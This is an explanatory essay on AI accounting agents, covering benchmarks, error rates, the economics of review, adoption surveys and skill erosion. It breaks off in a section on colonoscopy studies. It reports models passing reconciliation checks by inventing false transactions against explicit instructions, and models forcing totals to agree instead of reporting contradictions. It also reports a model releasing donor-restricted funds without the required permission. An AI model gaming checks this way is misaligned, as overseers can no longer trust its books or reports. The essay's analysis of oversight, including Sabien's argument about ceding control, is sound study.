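At least one model earned partial credit on more than 95 per cent of the tasks, according to Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*. But a partly correct reconciliation is hard to use, because someone has to work out which parts are correct.

Running an agent several times helps less than it would if its errors were random. Claude Fable 5 got 20 per cent of the tasks right at least once in eight runs. If it had a 9.5 per cent chance of success on every task and each run were independent, the figure would be about 55 per cent. The model tends to fail the same tasks every time, so a firm can't find most of its errors by running it again and looking for differences.

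These scores don't measure how much of an ordinary office's work AI can do. Leading models scored consistently high on Mercor's initial 599 candidate tasks, so Mercor kept the hardest companies to show differences between the models. The models would probably do much better on routine work. But Mercor also removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or to ask for missing information. Real bookkeepers have to do this constantly, so the test is easier than the job in that respect.

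The top three models could use the tools. In a sample of 74 of their poor results, no failure came from a tool, and errors of reasoning accounted for between 59 and 79 per cent of each model's failures. In one case, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted to a particular use. The amount was correct, but the release required the donor's written permission, and the model accepted a program director's report instead.

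Another example shows that two records can agree when both are wrong. A law firm had paid $23,500 to outside lawyers for work on a client's case and recorded it as an expense. It should have recorded the payment as an advance to the client, which is an asset. Muse Spark 1.1 compared the firm's list of advances with the matching account in the general ledger. Both came to zero because the $23,500 was missing from each, so the model reported that they agreed and suggested only relabelling $2,950 of other items. It had found the lawyers' bills but never opened the document that explained how the firm could recover the cost.

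With a budget of $50 per task, an average run cost about $32 with Claude Fable 5 and about $5 with Muse Spark 1.1, which scored within four percentage points of Claude. If Claude gets about one hard task in ten fully right, each correct answer costs more than $300, not including what the firm pays someone to check the answers.

### From a pile of documents to a balance sheet

University researchers with no accounting product to sell built a second test. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts from invented businesses. The models had to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each entry, and produce a balance sheet, which lists what a business owns and owes. GPT-5 did best, getting 46 per cent of the balance sheets exactly right.

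Addition errors caused much of the trouble for four of the six models. DeepSeek Chat produced a correct balance sheet only 7 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent when a program calculated the balance sheet from the model's entries. A firm can easily fix this by using ordinary software for the sums.

Wrong citations are a more serious problem. In a smaller set of bundles, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52 per cent of the entries in which it had the right account and amount. Firmer instructions to cite carefully hardly changed this. Auditors check an entry against its source document, so a correct entry with the wrong citation takes longer to verify, and an incorrect entry may look supported.

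Accuracy fell sharply as the accounts became more complex. Gemini 3 Flash got about nine in ten of the simplest balance sheets right and almost none of the hardest, which combined features such as foreign currencies, leases and deferred tax. Tumpati and colleagues used clean text, without the bad scans and missing pages of a real office, but they tested older or cheaper models than the best available by mid-2026.

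*Finch* (2025) comes closer to general office work. Its 172 workflows, made up of 384 tasks, come from real companies' email threads and spreadsheet histories, and include entering data, searching for information, calculating, checking and writing reports. GPT 5.1 Pro spent an average of 16.8 minutes on each workflow and passed 38.4 per cent. That result is from December 2025, so it is weak evidence of what the latest models can do, but its messy files make *Finch* a useful complement to tests on invented companies.

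### Tests by companies that sell accounting software

DualEntry, Digits and Penrose have all published tests of AI on accounting work. All three sell accounting software, so they have an interest in showing that general AI models are not good enough without a specialised product. Their results also predate the models released in September 2026.

DualEntry's accounting test has 101 tasks. In March 2026, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, got 77.3 per cent of them right, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. In April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 got 79.2 per cent, according to DualEntry's *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 scored 92 per cent on classifying transactions and creating journal entries, but only 50 per cent on the month-end close.

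These figures are less precise than they look. The March and April leaders differ by two tasks out of 101. DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* shows that the test has only 12 tasks on the month-end close, so a score of 50 per cent there means about six tasks. Newer models haven't always scored higher. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 80.2 per cent and the later Claude Opus 5 a score of 72.3 per cent, though some of that gap may be chance because the test has so few tasks. The lower scores on the close are more convincing, because Benchek and colleagues used a larger set of tasks and also found month-end work hard for AI.

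In *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, the company Digits tested AI models and outsourced accountants only on classifying transactions. It used 2,000 transactions from four businesses and judged the results against answers from a panel of professional accountants. The best general model got 81 per cent right, or 87 per cent with extra instructions and tools. Digits reports 97.8 per cent for its own product. In Digits' 2025 test, which used different transactions, no general model reached 70 per cent.

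A specialised product probably has an advantage here. The same payment to a taxi company may be a travel expense for one firm and a cost of serving customers for another, and software that holds the firm's past entries can use them to classify it. But Digits chose the test and scored its own product in it, so outsiders should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the 97.8 per cent figure. Benchek and colleagues found that an agent setup modelled on Ramp's raised scores by only 1.2 percentage points on average, although their setup lacked the specialised skills and learning from past work that a commercial product may have.

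### How small error rates add up

At 97.8 per cent accuracy, a firm with 500 entries a month would still have to correct 11 that were posted to the wrong account, and at 81 per cent it would have to correct 95.

The chance that all of a month's entries are correct falls quickly as their number grows. If each entry is right with probability p and errors are independent, all n are right with probability pⁿ. For 500 entries at 99 per cent accuracy, this is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. The table gives the results for a firm with 500 entries a month and 6,000 a year, before anyone checks the entries.

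| Accuracy per entry | Average errors in a month | Chance of a fully correct month | Chance of a fully correct year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 per cent | 5 | 0.7 per cent | practically zero |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.5 | 61 per cent | 0.25 per cent |
| 99.99 per cent | 0.05 | 95 per cent | 55 per cent |

To get a fully correct month 99 times in 100, the firm would need an error rate of about one in 50,000 entries.

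Errors are not really independent, though. An agent that misunderstands one supplier's contract will probably misclassify every invoice from that supplier. Suppose the 500 entries come from 100 suppliers, five from each, and the agent gets each supplier either entirely right or entirely wrong. At 99 per cent accuracy, the firm still averages five errors a month, but 37 per cent of its months have none. The errors come in groups of five, often in the same account, where they add up to a larger amount. A group may be easier to notice than five scattered errors, but it does more damage if nobody notices it.

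Errors can also carry through a calculation, because a wrong figure early on makes everything built on it wrong, even if each later step is correct. In *FinMaster* (2025), an older test, models got 58 per cent of single financial measures right, but only 37 per cent when a task combined several.

Most firms also don't need a month's books to be fully correct, since a $20 lunch in the wrong account won't change anybody's decision. Whether the errors stay small or grow matters more, and testing that requires keeping the same books for many months.

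### A year of one company's books

In AccountingBench, published in July 2025, Penrose gave AI models a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue and compared their books with those of a certified public accountant. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes Penrose as saying that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 per cent of the accountant's after the first month. Later, they were off by more than 15 per cent, or about half a million dollars.

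First-month performance would have been a poor guide for a firm deciding whether to hand over its books. In *AI In Accounting*, a summary by an accounting firm, Lee reports that some weaker models could not close even one month. Lee also reports that the models tended to revert to recording transactions when cash moved. This is the mistake in the insurance example, and it would also date the printing firm's credit sale to the day the customer paid.

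The models sometimes posted transactions before they had worked out what the source documents meant, and then had trouble correcting the resulting errors. Once the books contained enough errors, the models stopped trying to fix them. A person taking over in December would have had to go back through months of entries to find where the errors began.

AccountingBench used one company and models that are now more than a year old, so its 15 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to current models. But it is the only one of these tests in which a model's earlier mistakes carried over into its later work. APEX-Accounting starts each task from a fresh set of files, so a model with a higher score there could still accumulate errors over a year.

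### What reconciliation catches

The figures in the error table are for entries that nobody checks. With reconciliation, an error stays in the books only if the checks miss it. If the checks caught 95 per cent of errors and someone corrected them, a firm with 99 per cent accuracy per entry would have error-free books in 78 per cent of months, up from 0.7 per cent.

Few single checks catch that many errors. Suppose three of the firm's five errors a month are wrong amounts or missing payments, and two are payments recorded in the wrong account. Checking the books against the bank statement can find only the first three. Even if the firm does this perfectly, the chance that a month's books are fully correct is only about 13 per cent. To improve on that, the firm also needs to check how payments are classified, for example by asking the person who made each unusual purchase what it was for.

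Reconciliation also works only if the agent looks for the cause of a difference. In AccountingBench, models regularly passed the reconciliation checks even as their books went wrong. Penrose's explanation, quoted in a Hacker News thread, is that models could pass by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up", which Penrose had explicitly told them not to do. A false entry is worse than an unexplained difference because it removes the sign that something is wrong. One commenter replied that human bookkeepers also invent entries, known as plug entries, to make accounts balance. This is true, and it is a reason to check both human and AI bookkeepers.

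Tumpati and colleagues found a related problem when they gave models feedback about totals. The feedback helped the models make the numbers agree, even when the numbers shouldn't have agreed. A program calculated the balance sheet implied by a model's entries, reported where the model's own balance sheet differed, and let the model revise its answer once. For three models, this raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points. But some bundles of documents contained contradictions, such as an invoice with the wrong total, and the models should have reported these instead of producing a balance sheet. With the feedback, the rate of correctly identifying contradictions fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3, and 13 for Gemini 3 Flash, though the drop for Gemini could have been chance.

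A firm can reduce this risk by letting the agent report a difference but not post an entry to remove it. It can also require a source document for every entry, though the wrong citations in FinBalance suggest that someone would have to check that the agent cited the right one.

Using a second AI model to check the first may help less than it appears to. On one task in APEX-Accounting, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1, which come from different companies, both posted the same kind of incorrect cost difference, taken from the same source. If two models misread a document in the same way, their agreement isn't evidence that either is right.

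### The comparison with human bookkeepers

Human bookkeepers make mistakes too. The New York clearing house fined clerks for errors, and the census office ran each punched card twice, because both expected mistakes. An AI agent that got 1 per cent of entries wrong would be an improvement if bookkeepers got 2 per cent wrong, but alarming if they got only 0.1 per cent wrong.

The available comparisons between AI and people give mixed results. In APEX-Accounting, independent experts solved 20 of the tasks from scratch and matched the reference answer on 19. They differed on 3 of 276 criteria, or about 1 per cent, while the best AI model missed almost 44 per cent. The gap is large, but Mercor had selected tasks that were hard for AI models rather than for people. Mercor also treated the three differences as possible defects in the test and sent the task containing them back for revision, so the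 1 per cent figure is not a reliable measure of human error.

In the Digits test, five general models beat the outsourced accountants. The best model got 81 per cent right, so the accountants got less than that. But classification depends heavily on knowing the business, and an outsider may have little more than a payee and an amount to go on. An in-house bookkeeper who can ask a colleague about a purchase might do much better. An earlier edition of the test, Digits' *Beyond the Hype*, used 12 paid accountants as its human baseline, a small sample for estimating how often accountants in general make mistakes.

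AccountingBench cannot show human error because it treated the accountant's books as correct and scored the models on how closely their books matched. If the accountant had made a mistake that a model avoided, the model would have lost marks.

None of these tests compares AI with the usual office arrangement, where one person does the work and another reviews it. They also mostly leave out people working with AI. In a field study described by MIT Sloan, accountants using AI software closed their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner.

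For a firm, the errors that remain after review matter more than the errors in the first draft. Suppose a bookkeeper makes five errors a month and review catches 90 per cent of them, leaving an average of 0.5. An agent makes 2.5 errors a month, but they look more plausible and review catches only half, leaving 1.25. The final accounts then contain more than twice as many errors with the agent as with the bookkeeper. If review caught 90 per cent of the agent's errors too, they would contain half as many. To find out which case is closer to its own, a firm could have an outside accountant check a sample of entries from months kept by people and months kept by an agent, without knowing which is which, and count the errors that review had missed.

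## Why firms and public offices hand the work over

An office saves money by giving a task to AI if the AI's fee, the cost of checking its work and the expected cost of its remaining errors add up to less than a person's pay and the expected cost of that person's errors. For a single item, such as an invoice, the condition is

a + rk + e(1 − rd)L < h + fL

On the left, a is the AI's cost per item, r is the share of items someone reviews, k is the cost of one review, e is the share of items the AI gets wrong, d is the share of errors a review finds, and L is the average cost of an error that stays in the books. On the right, h is the cost of having a person do the item and f is the share the person gets wrong. A manager can change r more easily than the other variables.

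### A month of invoices

The figures in this example are invented. An office processes 1,000 supplier invoices a month. A clerk on $30 an hour spends six minutes on each, which costs $3, and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. An AI agent costs 20 cents an invoice and gets 2 per cent wrong. A clerk can review an invoice in four minutes, which costs $2, and finds nine errors in ten. An undetected error costs $40 on average, mostly in staff time when a supplier complains about a wrong payment.

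| | Clerk, no review | AI, 10 per cent sample | AI, every invoice reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doing the work | $3,000 | $200 | $200 |
| Reviewing it | $0 | $200 | $2,000 |
| Errors left in the books | 10 | 18.2 | 2 |
| Cost of those errors at $40 each | $400 | $728 | $80 |
| Total | $3,400 | $1,128 | $2,280 |
| Total if each error costs $300 | $6,000 | $5,860 | $2,800 |

The office saves two thirds of the clerk's cost if it reviews a 10 per cent sample of invoices, and one third if it reviews them all. The full review costs $1,800 more than the sample and prevents about 16 more errors, so it is worth the money only if the average error costs more than $111. At $300 an error, with the cost of errors included, the sample is barely cheaper than the clerk, and the full review costs about $3,000 less than either.

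A reviewer who checks a sample of 100 invoices a month would catch, on average, fewer than two of the 20 errors. The check is mainly useful for measuring how often the agent is wrong, but it does so slowly. The reviewer would find no errors in about one month in six, so finding none is poor evidence that the agent has improved.

Many offices already have a second person review the clerk's work. If that review also costs $2 an invoice, the clerk's total rises to $5,040, and the office can switch to AI, keep reviewing every invoice and still save $2,760 a month. So an office that already reviews its clerk's work can gain more from AI than one that doesn't, provided that it keeps its reviews.

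But the reviews are an obvious place to cut, because review time appears in this month's budget along with wages and software, while the cost of errors comes later and often falls on another department. A manager who looked only at the budget would see spending fall from $3,000 to $2,200 with a full review and to $400 with a review of only a sample.

Much of the cost of a public office's errors may fall outside its budget. Suppose that each error costs $300, of which the office bears $40 and the person wrongly billed or refused bears the rest. The office then saves $1,152 a month by reviewing a sample instead of everything, but the total cost to the office and the people affected rises by $3,060. A private firm can also push costs onto its customers, but they can usually take their business elsewhere, which taxpayers can't do.

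The comparison also leaves out the expense and difficulty of stopping later, so an office can make the right choice by this measure every month and still become dependent.

### The study by Choi and Xie

*Human + AI in Accounting*, a 2025 working paper by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, examines how AI changes accountants' work. Choi and Xie worked with a company whose software classifies transactions, records accruals, reconciles accounts and gives confidence scores for its suggestions. Benchek and colleagues cite a later version of the paper in the *Journal of Accounting Research*.

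Choi and Xie surveyed 277 accountants in November 2024 and March 2025. About a tenth of them used AI in their daily routine and another tenth had never tried it, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. Nearly all were customers of the software company, according to the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), so they were not a cross-section of the profession. Choi and Xie also analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms, and ran a pilot experiment that randomly assigned some participants to work with AI.

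Accountants who used AI extensively spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week, and more time talking to clients and checking quality. The gain is much smaller than one might expect from the invoice example because data entry is only part of an accountant's job. Saving time also doesn't lower the wage bill by itself, so the firm benefits only if the accountant does something useful with the 3.5 hours or if the firm eventually needs fewer accountants.

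Accountants who used AI closed the month's books 7.5 days sooner. The average accountant took about 21.6 days after the end of the month, so this cuts the wait by about a third, to two weeks. Managers then learn about a bad month early enough to act before the next one ends.

Firms using AI also had ledgers that were 12 per cent more detailed, measured by the number of accounts in use. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) gives the example of payroll, which a firm might divide into bonuses, benefits and meals. This helps a manager see where the money goes. But the number of accounts is a weak measure of quality, because it doesn't show whether the right transactions are in them.

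The most quoted result is that AI users supported 55 per cent more clients per week. CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) adds that the number of unique clients did not differ significantly. AI users may have dealt with the same clients more often, which is useful but would not let a firm take on half as much business again.

All four of these results are correlations. In the trial registration for *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), Choi and Xie acknowledge that the firms in their field data had chosen to use AI. A well-run firm whose staff hand in receipts on time may be more likely to buy new software, but it would close its books quickly anyway. An early outline of the project, *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, describes a plan to use differences in when firms received the software. Comparing each firm before and after adoption with firms still waiting would remove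 the effect of lasting differences between firms, but not the effect of a new finance manager who arrived in the same month as the software.

The experiment gives better evidence of cause because it assigned access to AI at random. Participants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately. However, it was a pilot that planned for only 50 accountants in each group and tested short tasks. It supports the claim that AI can speed up classification, but doesn't establish that AI takes a week off the close.

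### Experience and the value of a review

More experienced accountants used AI more for simple work and less for hard work. Those with one standard deviation more experience used it 6 per cent more to categorise transactions and 3 per cent less for accruals. More experienced accountants were also more likely to step in when the software's confidence score was low. Less experienced accountants sometimes relied on low-confidence suggestions and sometimes ignored good ones, according to passages quoted by CFO Dive. They also gained less from the software.

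The invoice example assumes that a review finds nine errors in ten. If a junior reviewer found only half of them, a full review would leave ten errors in the books, as many as the clerk made. The office would still save money, but the $2,000 a month it spent on reviews would not have made its books more accurate. Experience doesn't remove the problem. MIT Sloan quotes Choi and Xie's concern that accountants in general "tend to still follow AI's suggestions" on uncertain transactions, even though 62 per cent of those surveyed were worried about AI errors.

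Large companies show a similar pattern of faster and cheaper work. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *AI and the accounting profession* describes a study of about 6,800 public companies between 2014 and 2023, which used 76 million job advertisements to identify companies investing in the kinds of AI that preceded today's language models. Each AI specialist a company hired for accounting work was associated with about five fewer advertisements for jobs requiring accounting skills. Companies that used more AI filed their annual reports about five days sooner and paid roughly $425,000 less for audits, with no meaningful change in how often they had to restate their accounts. These are correlations too. The steady restatement rate suggests that serious errors did not become more common, but restatements don't capture everyday mistakes or serious errors that go undiscovered.

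### How many firms use AI, and how much they delegate

AI use is much lower in official statistics than in surveys by companies that sell software. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), based on the bureau's regular, nationally representative survey of businesses, reports that 19.8 per cent of American firms were using AI in early May 2026. In finance and insurance, the share was 33.9 per cent. Use had grown since December among firms with at least 20 employees, but not significantly among smaller ones.

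Earlier figures from this survey probably missed a good deal of AI use in office work. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's explanation that some firms had answered no even though they used AI for accounting or hiring. A rise in reported use after the change may therefore be due more to the new wording than to firms using more AI.

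*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one function between November 2025 and January 2026. These adopters accounted for 32 per cent of employment because large firms are more likely to use AI. Of the firms that used it, 57 per cent used it in three functions or fewer.

Intuit, which makes the accounting program QuickBooks, paid for an online survey of 725 American accounting professionals in May 2026, reported in Insightful Accountant's *Intuit Releases 2026 Accountant Tech Survey*. Intuit benefits if accountants believe their competitors already use AI, and people who answer online surveys for a reward may be keener on technology than others. The investment bank Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its own training programme for small businesses in August 2026, as The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small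 businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* covers a survey of workers by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the polling company Ipsos.

| Survey | Any use of AI | Deeper use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official survey, from the U.S. Census Bureau | 19.8 per cent of firms | |
| Intuit, from Insightful Accountant | 88 per cent of accounting professionals, for at least one client service in the past year | 30 per cent call AI embedded, meaning the default in daily work |
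| Goldman Sachs, from The Tribune | 86 per cent of businesses | 15 per cent have fully integrated it into their core operations |
| Chamber Foundation, from MHL News | Half of workers at small businesses | 6 per cent of those users automate work with minimal human involvement |

The 88 per cent and the 19.8 per cent don't contradict each other, because the surveys asked different people different questions. An accountant who once asked a chatbot to summarise a client's contract counts towards the first figure. Even surveys of managers can disagree widely. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026, in Japanese) describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, which found that 78 per cent of the American firms used some form of AI. Across the four countries, about nine in ten firms had seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity in the previous three years.

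Delegating work to AI is much rarer than using it. In Intuit's survey, 54 per cent used AI only when the situation called for it, and 22 per cent had let it get a piece of tax work ready for a person to review. When asked what they would prefer, 40 per cent wanted a support tool, 34 per cent wanted AI to draft and a person to sign off, and 6 per cent wanted AI to work autonomously. Among the Goldman Sachs graduates who used AI, only 18 per cent used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*.

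Some firms are arranging their staff around AI. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* lists bookkeeping among the four most common uses of AI in small businesses. Because of AI, 26 per cent of the businesses surveyed had skipped a full-time hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid someone off. They were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off. A firm that never hires a bookkeeper has nobody to do the books if the software fails.

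Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* reports a US Chamber of Commerce survey in which 75 per cent of small businesses using AI expected limits on access to hurt their profits. The Chamber lobbies for business, and the owners were guessing. Their answers suggest they find AI useful, but a business that expects lower profits without a tool may still be able to manage without it.

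### The two investment firms

Even if most firms still check what AI does, competition might force them to stop. Duncan Sabien makes this argument in *Takeover Not Required*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of highly capable AI. He argues more broadly that AI will not have to seize control of important systems, because people will hand them over willingly. AI makes work cheaper and faster, and people soon come to expect improvements that once seemed remarkable.

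Sabien imagines two investment firms with equally powerful AI systems for day trading. At the first firm, a team studies every recommendation before acting on it. They ask the AI for an explanation and, if it is unclear, examine the AI's code and run simulations. The second firm follows its AI's recommendations blindly. If the AI already reliably outperforms human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Sabien concludes that people who insist on keeping control will be "thoroughly outcompeted".

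The argument depends on that condition. A firm that blindly follows a bad trader loses money faster. In bookkeeping, AI may be reliable enough for routine classification, but even the best models get only about one in ten hard month-end tasks fully right.

Speed is also usually worth less in bookkeeping than in trading. A trading firm can earn more by making more trades, but a furniture maker with 1,000 invoices a month doesn't get more invoices by processing them in an hour. In the example, it saves $1,152 a month, after paying for the extra errors, by checking a 10 per cent sample instead of every invoice. That saving is unlikely to drive out a competitor that still checks every invoice.

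An accounting practice that sells bookkeeping to other firms is in a different position. Excluding the cost of errors, 1,000 invoices cost it $2,200 if it reviews them all and $400 if it reviews a sample. A practice that reviewed only a sample could charge $1,000, make a profit and take customers from a competitor that reviewed every invoice and would lose money at that price. Sabien's argument applies well here, perhaps even before AI is reliable. A trading firm can see its losses quickly, but a bookkeeping client may not discover for a year that its books are wrong, and until then the cheaper practice seems to offer the same service for less.

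Sabien's example leaves out a middle course that bookkeeping allows. The careful firm has to study each trade in advance because it can't take back a trade that loses money. An office can let an agent post an entry at once, then review it the following week and correct it if necessary. It can hold back the few actions that are hard to undo, such as payments to new suppliers, until someone approves them. The office then has up-to-date books and keeps its reviews, though it still has to pay for them.

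### Audits, liability and the signature

Professional rules make unchecked work riskier for accountants than for Sabien's traders. An accountant who signs off a client's accounts may face a lawsuit or a disciplinary case if the accounts are wrong, and can't blame the software. Clients pay partly for this accountability. In Intuit's survey, 41 per cent of accountants chose trust and liability as the main reason clients would keep paying for human expertise.

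The profession has begun to apply these duties to AI. In December 2025, the South African Institute of Chartered Accountants published ethics case studies about accountants who used AI without disclosing it or verifying the output, according to IT-Online. The same article reports a survey by the research company IDC, paid for by the audit software company Caseware, in which 73 per cent of American respondents thought auditors should always validate AI output they rely on for their conclusions. *The AI revolution in accounting is real. So is the new risk*, an opinion piece in Accounting Today, argues that autonomous AI is a liability in audit because it leaves no "traceable chain of accountability". It recommends systems that link every output to a source document and let a person inspect and override each step.

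Liability raises L, the cost of an error, but only for errors that someone discovers. Suppose that a discovered error costs the accountant an extra $1,000 in compensation and lost business. If one error in ten is discovered, the average cost of an error rises by $100 to $140, which is above the $111 at which a full review pays for itself. If only one in 20 is discovered, the average cost is $90, and the sample is cheaper again. Audits therefore protect against unchecked work to the extent that they find errors, and a severe penalty does little if hardly anyone incurs it.

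Better AI also weakens the case for reviewing everything. If the agent's error rate fell from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the average error would have to cost more than $1,111 before a full review was worthwhile. A reviewer who checked all 1,000 invoices each month would find about two errors, and would probably struggle to stay attentive. Sabien's argument is therefore likely to apply to more of the work as AI improves, even if the law stays the same.

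Requiring a signature may not stop firms and public offices from handing the work over. It establishes who is responsible, but not how carefully that person checks the work. Reviewing 1,000 invoices takes about 67 hours at four minutes each and less than three hours at ten seconds each, and the signer is equally liable either way. The threat of a lawsuit gives the signer a reason to take longer, but a fixed fee and competition give them a reason to hurry.

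## How people lose the ability to do the work by hand

A reviewer can find a machine's mistakes only if they still know how to do the work themselves. People can lose that knowledge while a machine does the work, a process researchers call skill erosion. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes how accountants at a firm in Finland lost their skill in one part of their work because they depended on a program for it, and how they struggled when managers removed the program. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) adds more interviews from the same firm and a theory of how the accountants lost the skill.

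Both papers call the firm AccComp to keep it anonymous. It has nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units keeps the books of other companies. The researchers came across the case by accident in November 2016, when they interviewed 13 employees about automation in general and three experienced accountants mentioned that they were struggling with a task a program used to do for them. The researchers then interviewed two managers at the program's supplier and went back to AccComp several times, where they were careful not to bring up skill loss until the accountants did. By September 2020 they had held 25 interviews with 16 people.

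### The fixed-asset program

Fixed assets are things a firm keeps for years, such as buildings, vehicles and machines. Accountants spread the cost of each one over the years the firm uses it, which they call depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a firm's accounts can differ from the depreciation it claims for tax, and someone has to keep track of the difference.

Suppose a firm buys a machine for €100,000 and writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, while the tax rules let it deduct 25 per cent of the remaining value each year. Its tax deduction is €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second, so after two years it has deducted €23,750 more for tax than in its accounts. From the fifth year the tax deduction is below €10,000, and the difference starts to shrink. A firm with hundreds of machines bought in different years has hundreds of these differences. If nobody records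 them, it is hard to work out later where a mismatch came from. The law gives little practical guidance on the forms, so accountants learn mainly by doing the work.

AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand until 2008, when the firm bought a program made for the purpose. (The 2018 paper dates the program's use from 2005.) The accountants typed in the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method. The program calculated the rest, produced a report laid out like the tax office's form, and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The supplier updated it whenever the law changed.

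In 2015, senior managers decided to put all of AccComp's accounting on one system. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. They had asked for some functions in advance, but couldn't give a full list because they didn't know everything the old program did. One accountant remembered people discussing a "luxury feature" they had decided to leave out, which turned out to be the function that recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax returns.

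Nobody recorded the differences by hand either. Some months later, the tax office and AccComp's clients began asking why balance sheets didn't match, and one client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reported in 2018 that two years of entries were missing, although an accountant they quoted remembered noticing the gap after one year. AccComp had made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching them to the others, but that person disliked the change of system and left soon after. The firm had to hire consultants from the old program's supplier, who reconstructed the differences in a spreadsheet and produced correct tax reports.

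The accountants then relearned the work. They looked up old clients' records in an offline copy of the program and copied its forms into Excel to work out how it reached its results. They read the manual and the tax law, questioned colleagues in other departments, and wrote instructions for one another. AccComp held workshops on example cases and sent accountants on Chamber of Commerce courses, with attendance now compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving. The firm later tried to add some automation to the new system, but this time it wanted the accountants to understand what the software was doing.

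AccComp could file correct reports before its own accountants had recovered their skills, because the supplier's consultants still knew how to do the work. Their help shortened T, the time until a substitute was running. If the supplier had gone out of business, or all its customers had lost the program in the same week, AccComp might have waited much longer. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also note that a firm in this position has less bargaining power with its supplier, so skill erosion can lead to lock-in.

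### How reliance weakened the skill

Fixed-asset accounting is tedious, and a firm can make it easier in two ways. Its accountants can practise until they work quickly, which takes a long time, or it can buy a program, which helps at once. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that the program undermines the skill that practice builds. A reliable program makes people complacent. They assume all is well without checking, and they give up the habits that maintain their skill.

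Accountants at AccComp stopped thinking about the steps the program took, until some no longer knew that certain steps existed. They also stopped keeping up with the rules. One accountant didn't pay attention during training on new tax law because the supplier would put the changes into the program anyway. They stopped checking reports before sending them to the tax office, and when the office had a question, another accountant pasted in the answer the program suggested. This goes further than automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, because accountants who don't check never see the contrary evidence.

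As the skill fades, doing the work by hand becomes harder, so the program looks more valuable and people rely on it more. The accountants were caught in this loop, and a similar one affected their managers. The program saved time and caused no visible errors, so managers had little reason to insist on training. They encouraged most of the accountants to attend outside courses but didn't require it, and they never tested anyone's knowledge of fixed assets. With less training, the accountants had even less reason to think about the work.

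Some people at AccComp had little skill to lose. One accountant had never done fixed-asset accounting before the program arrived, so she had never learned to do it by hand. An office can lose a skill this way even if nobody forgets it. If ten accountants can do a job by hand, one of them retires each year, and each replacement learns only the software, then after ten years nobody in the office can do the job by hand.

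### Why neither workers nor managers noticed

AccComp's managers saw only good signs. The program made no errors that anyone noticed, the tax office asked fewer questions than before, and the accountants had more time for other work. The accountants weren't worried either, and one told the researchers that there had been no danger because the program worked. The accountants could no longer do the task by hand, but nobody noticed because they never had to.

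The program's ability to explain its calculations may have worsened the loss of skill. The accountants rarely used this feature, but knowing that an explanation was available reassured them. The head of the accounting unit, who knew fixed-asset work well, asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from. She was surprised to hear that they came from the program's report.

Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, calls the program "too perfect" in an interview with Athow (2025, *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating...*). Penttinen adds that firms are reluctant to let researchers study their failures. Similar cases may therefore be more common than published evidence suggests, although the AccComp study can't show how common.

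Only four of the people interviewed had lost the skill themselves. They described past years from memory, and nobody had tested their skills before or after. AccComp's program followed fixed rules and was far more reliable at its one task than today's AI agents are at a hard month-end close. A bookkeeper who has to correct an agent every week still gets some practice. The case is therefore a better guide to what might happen once an AI system almost never makes a mistake than to the effects of today's agents.

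### Experiments that measured skill

Researchers have been able to measure doctors' skill at colonoscopy before and after the use of AI. The doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

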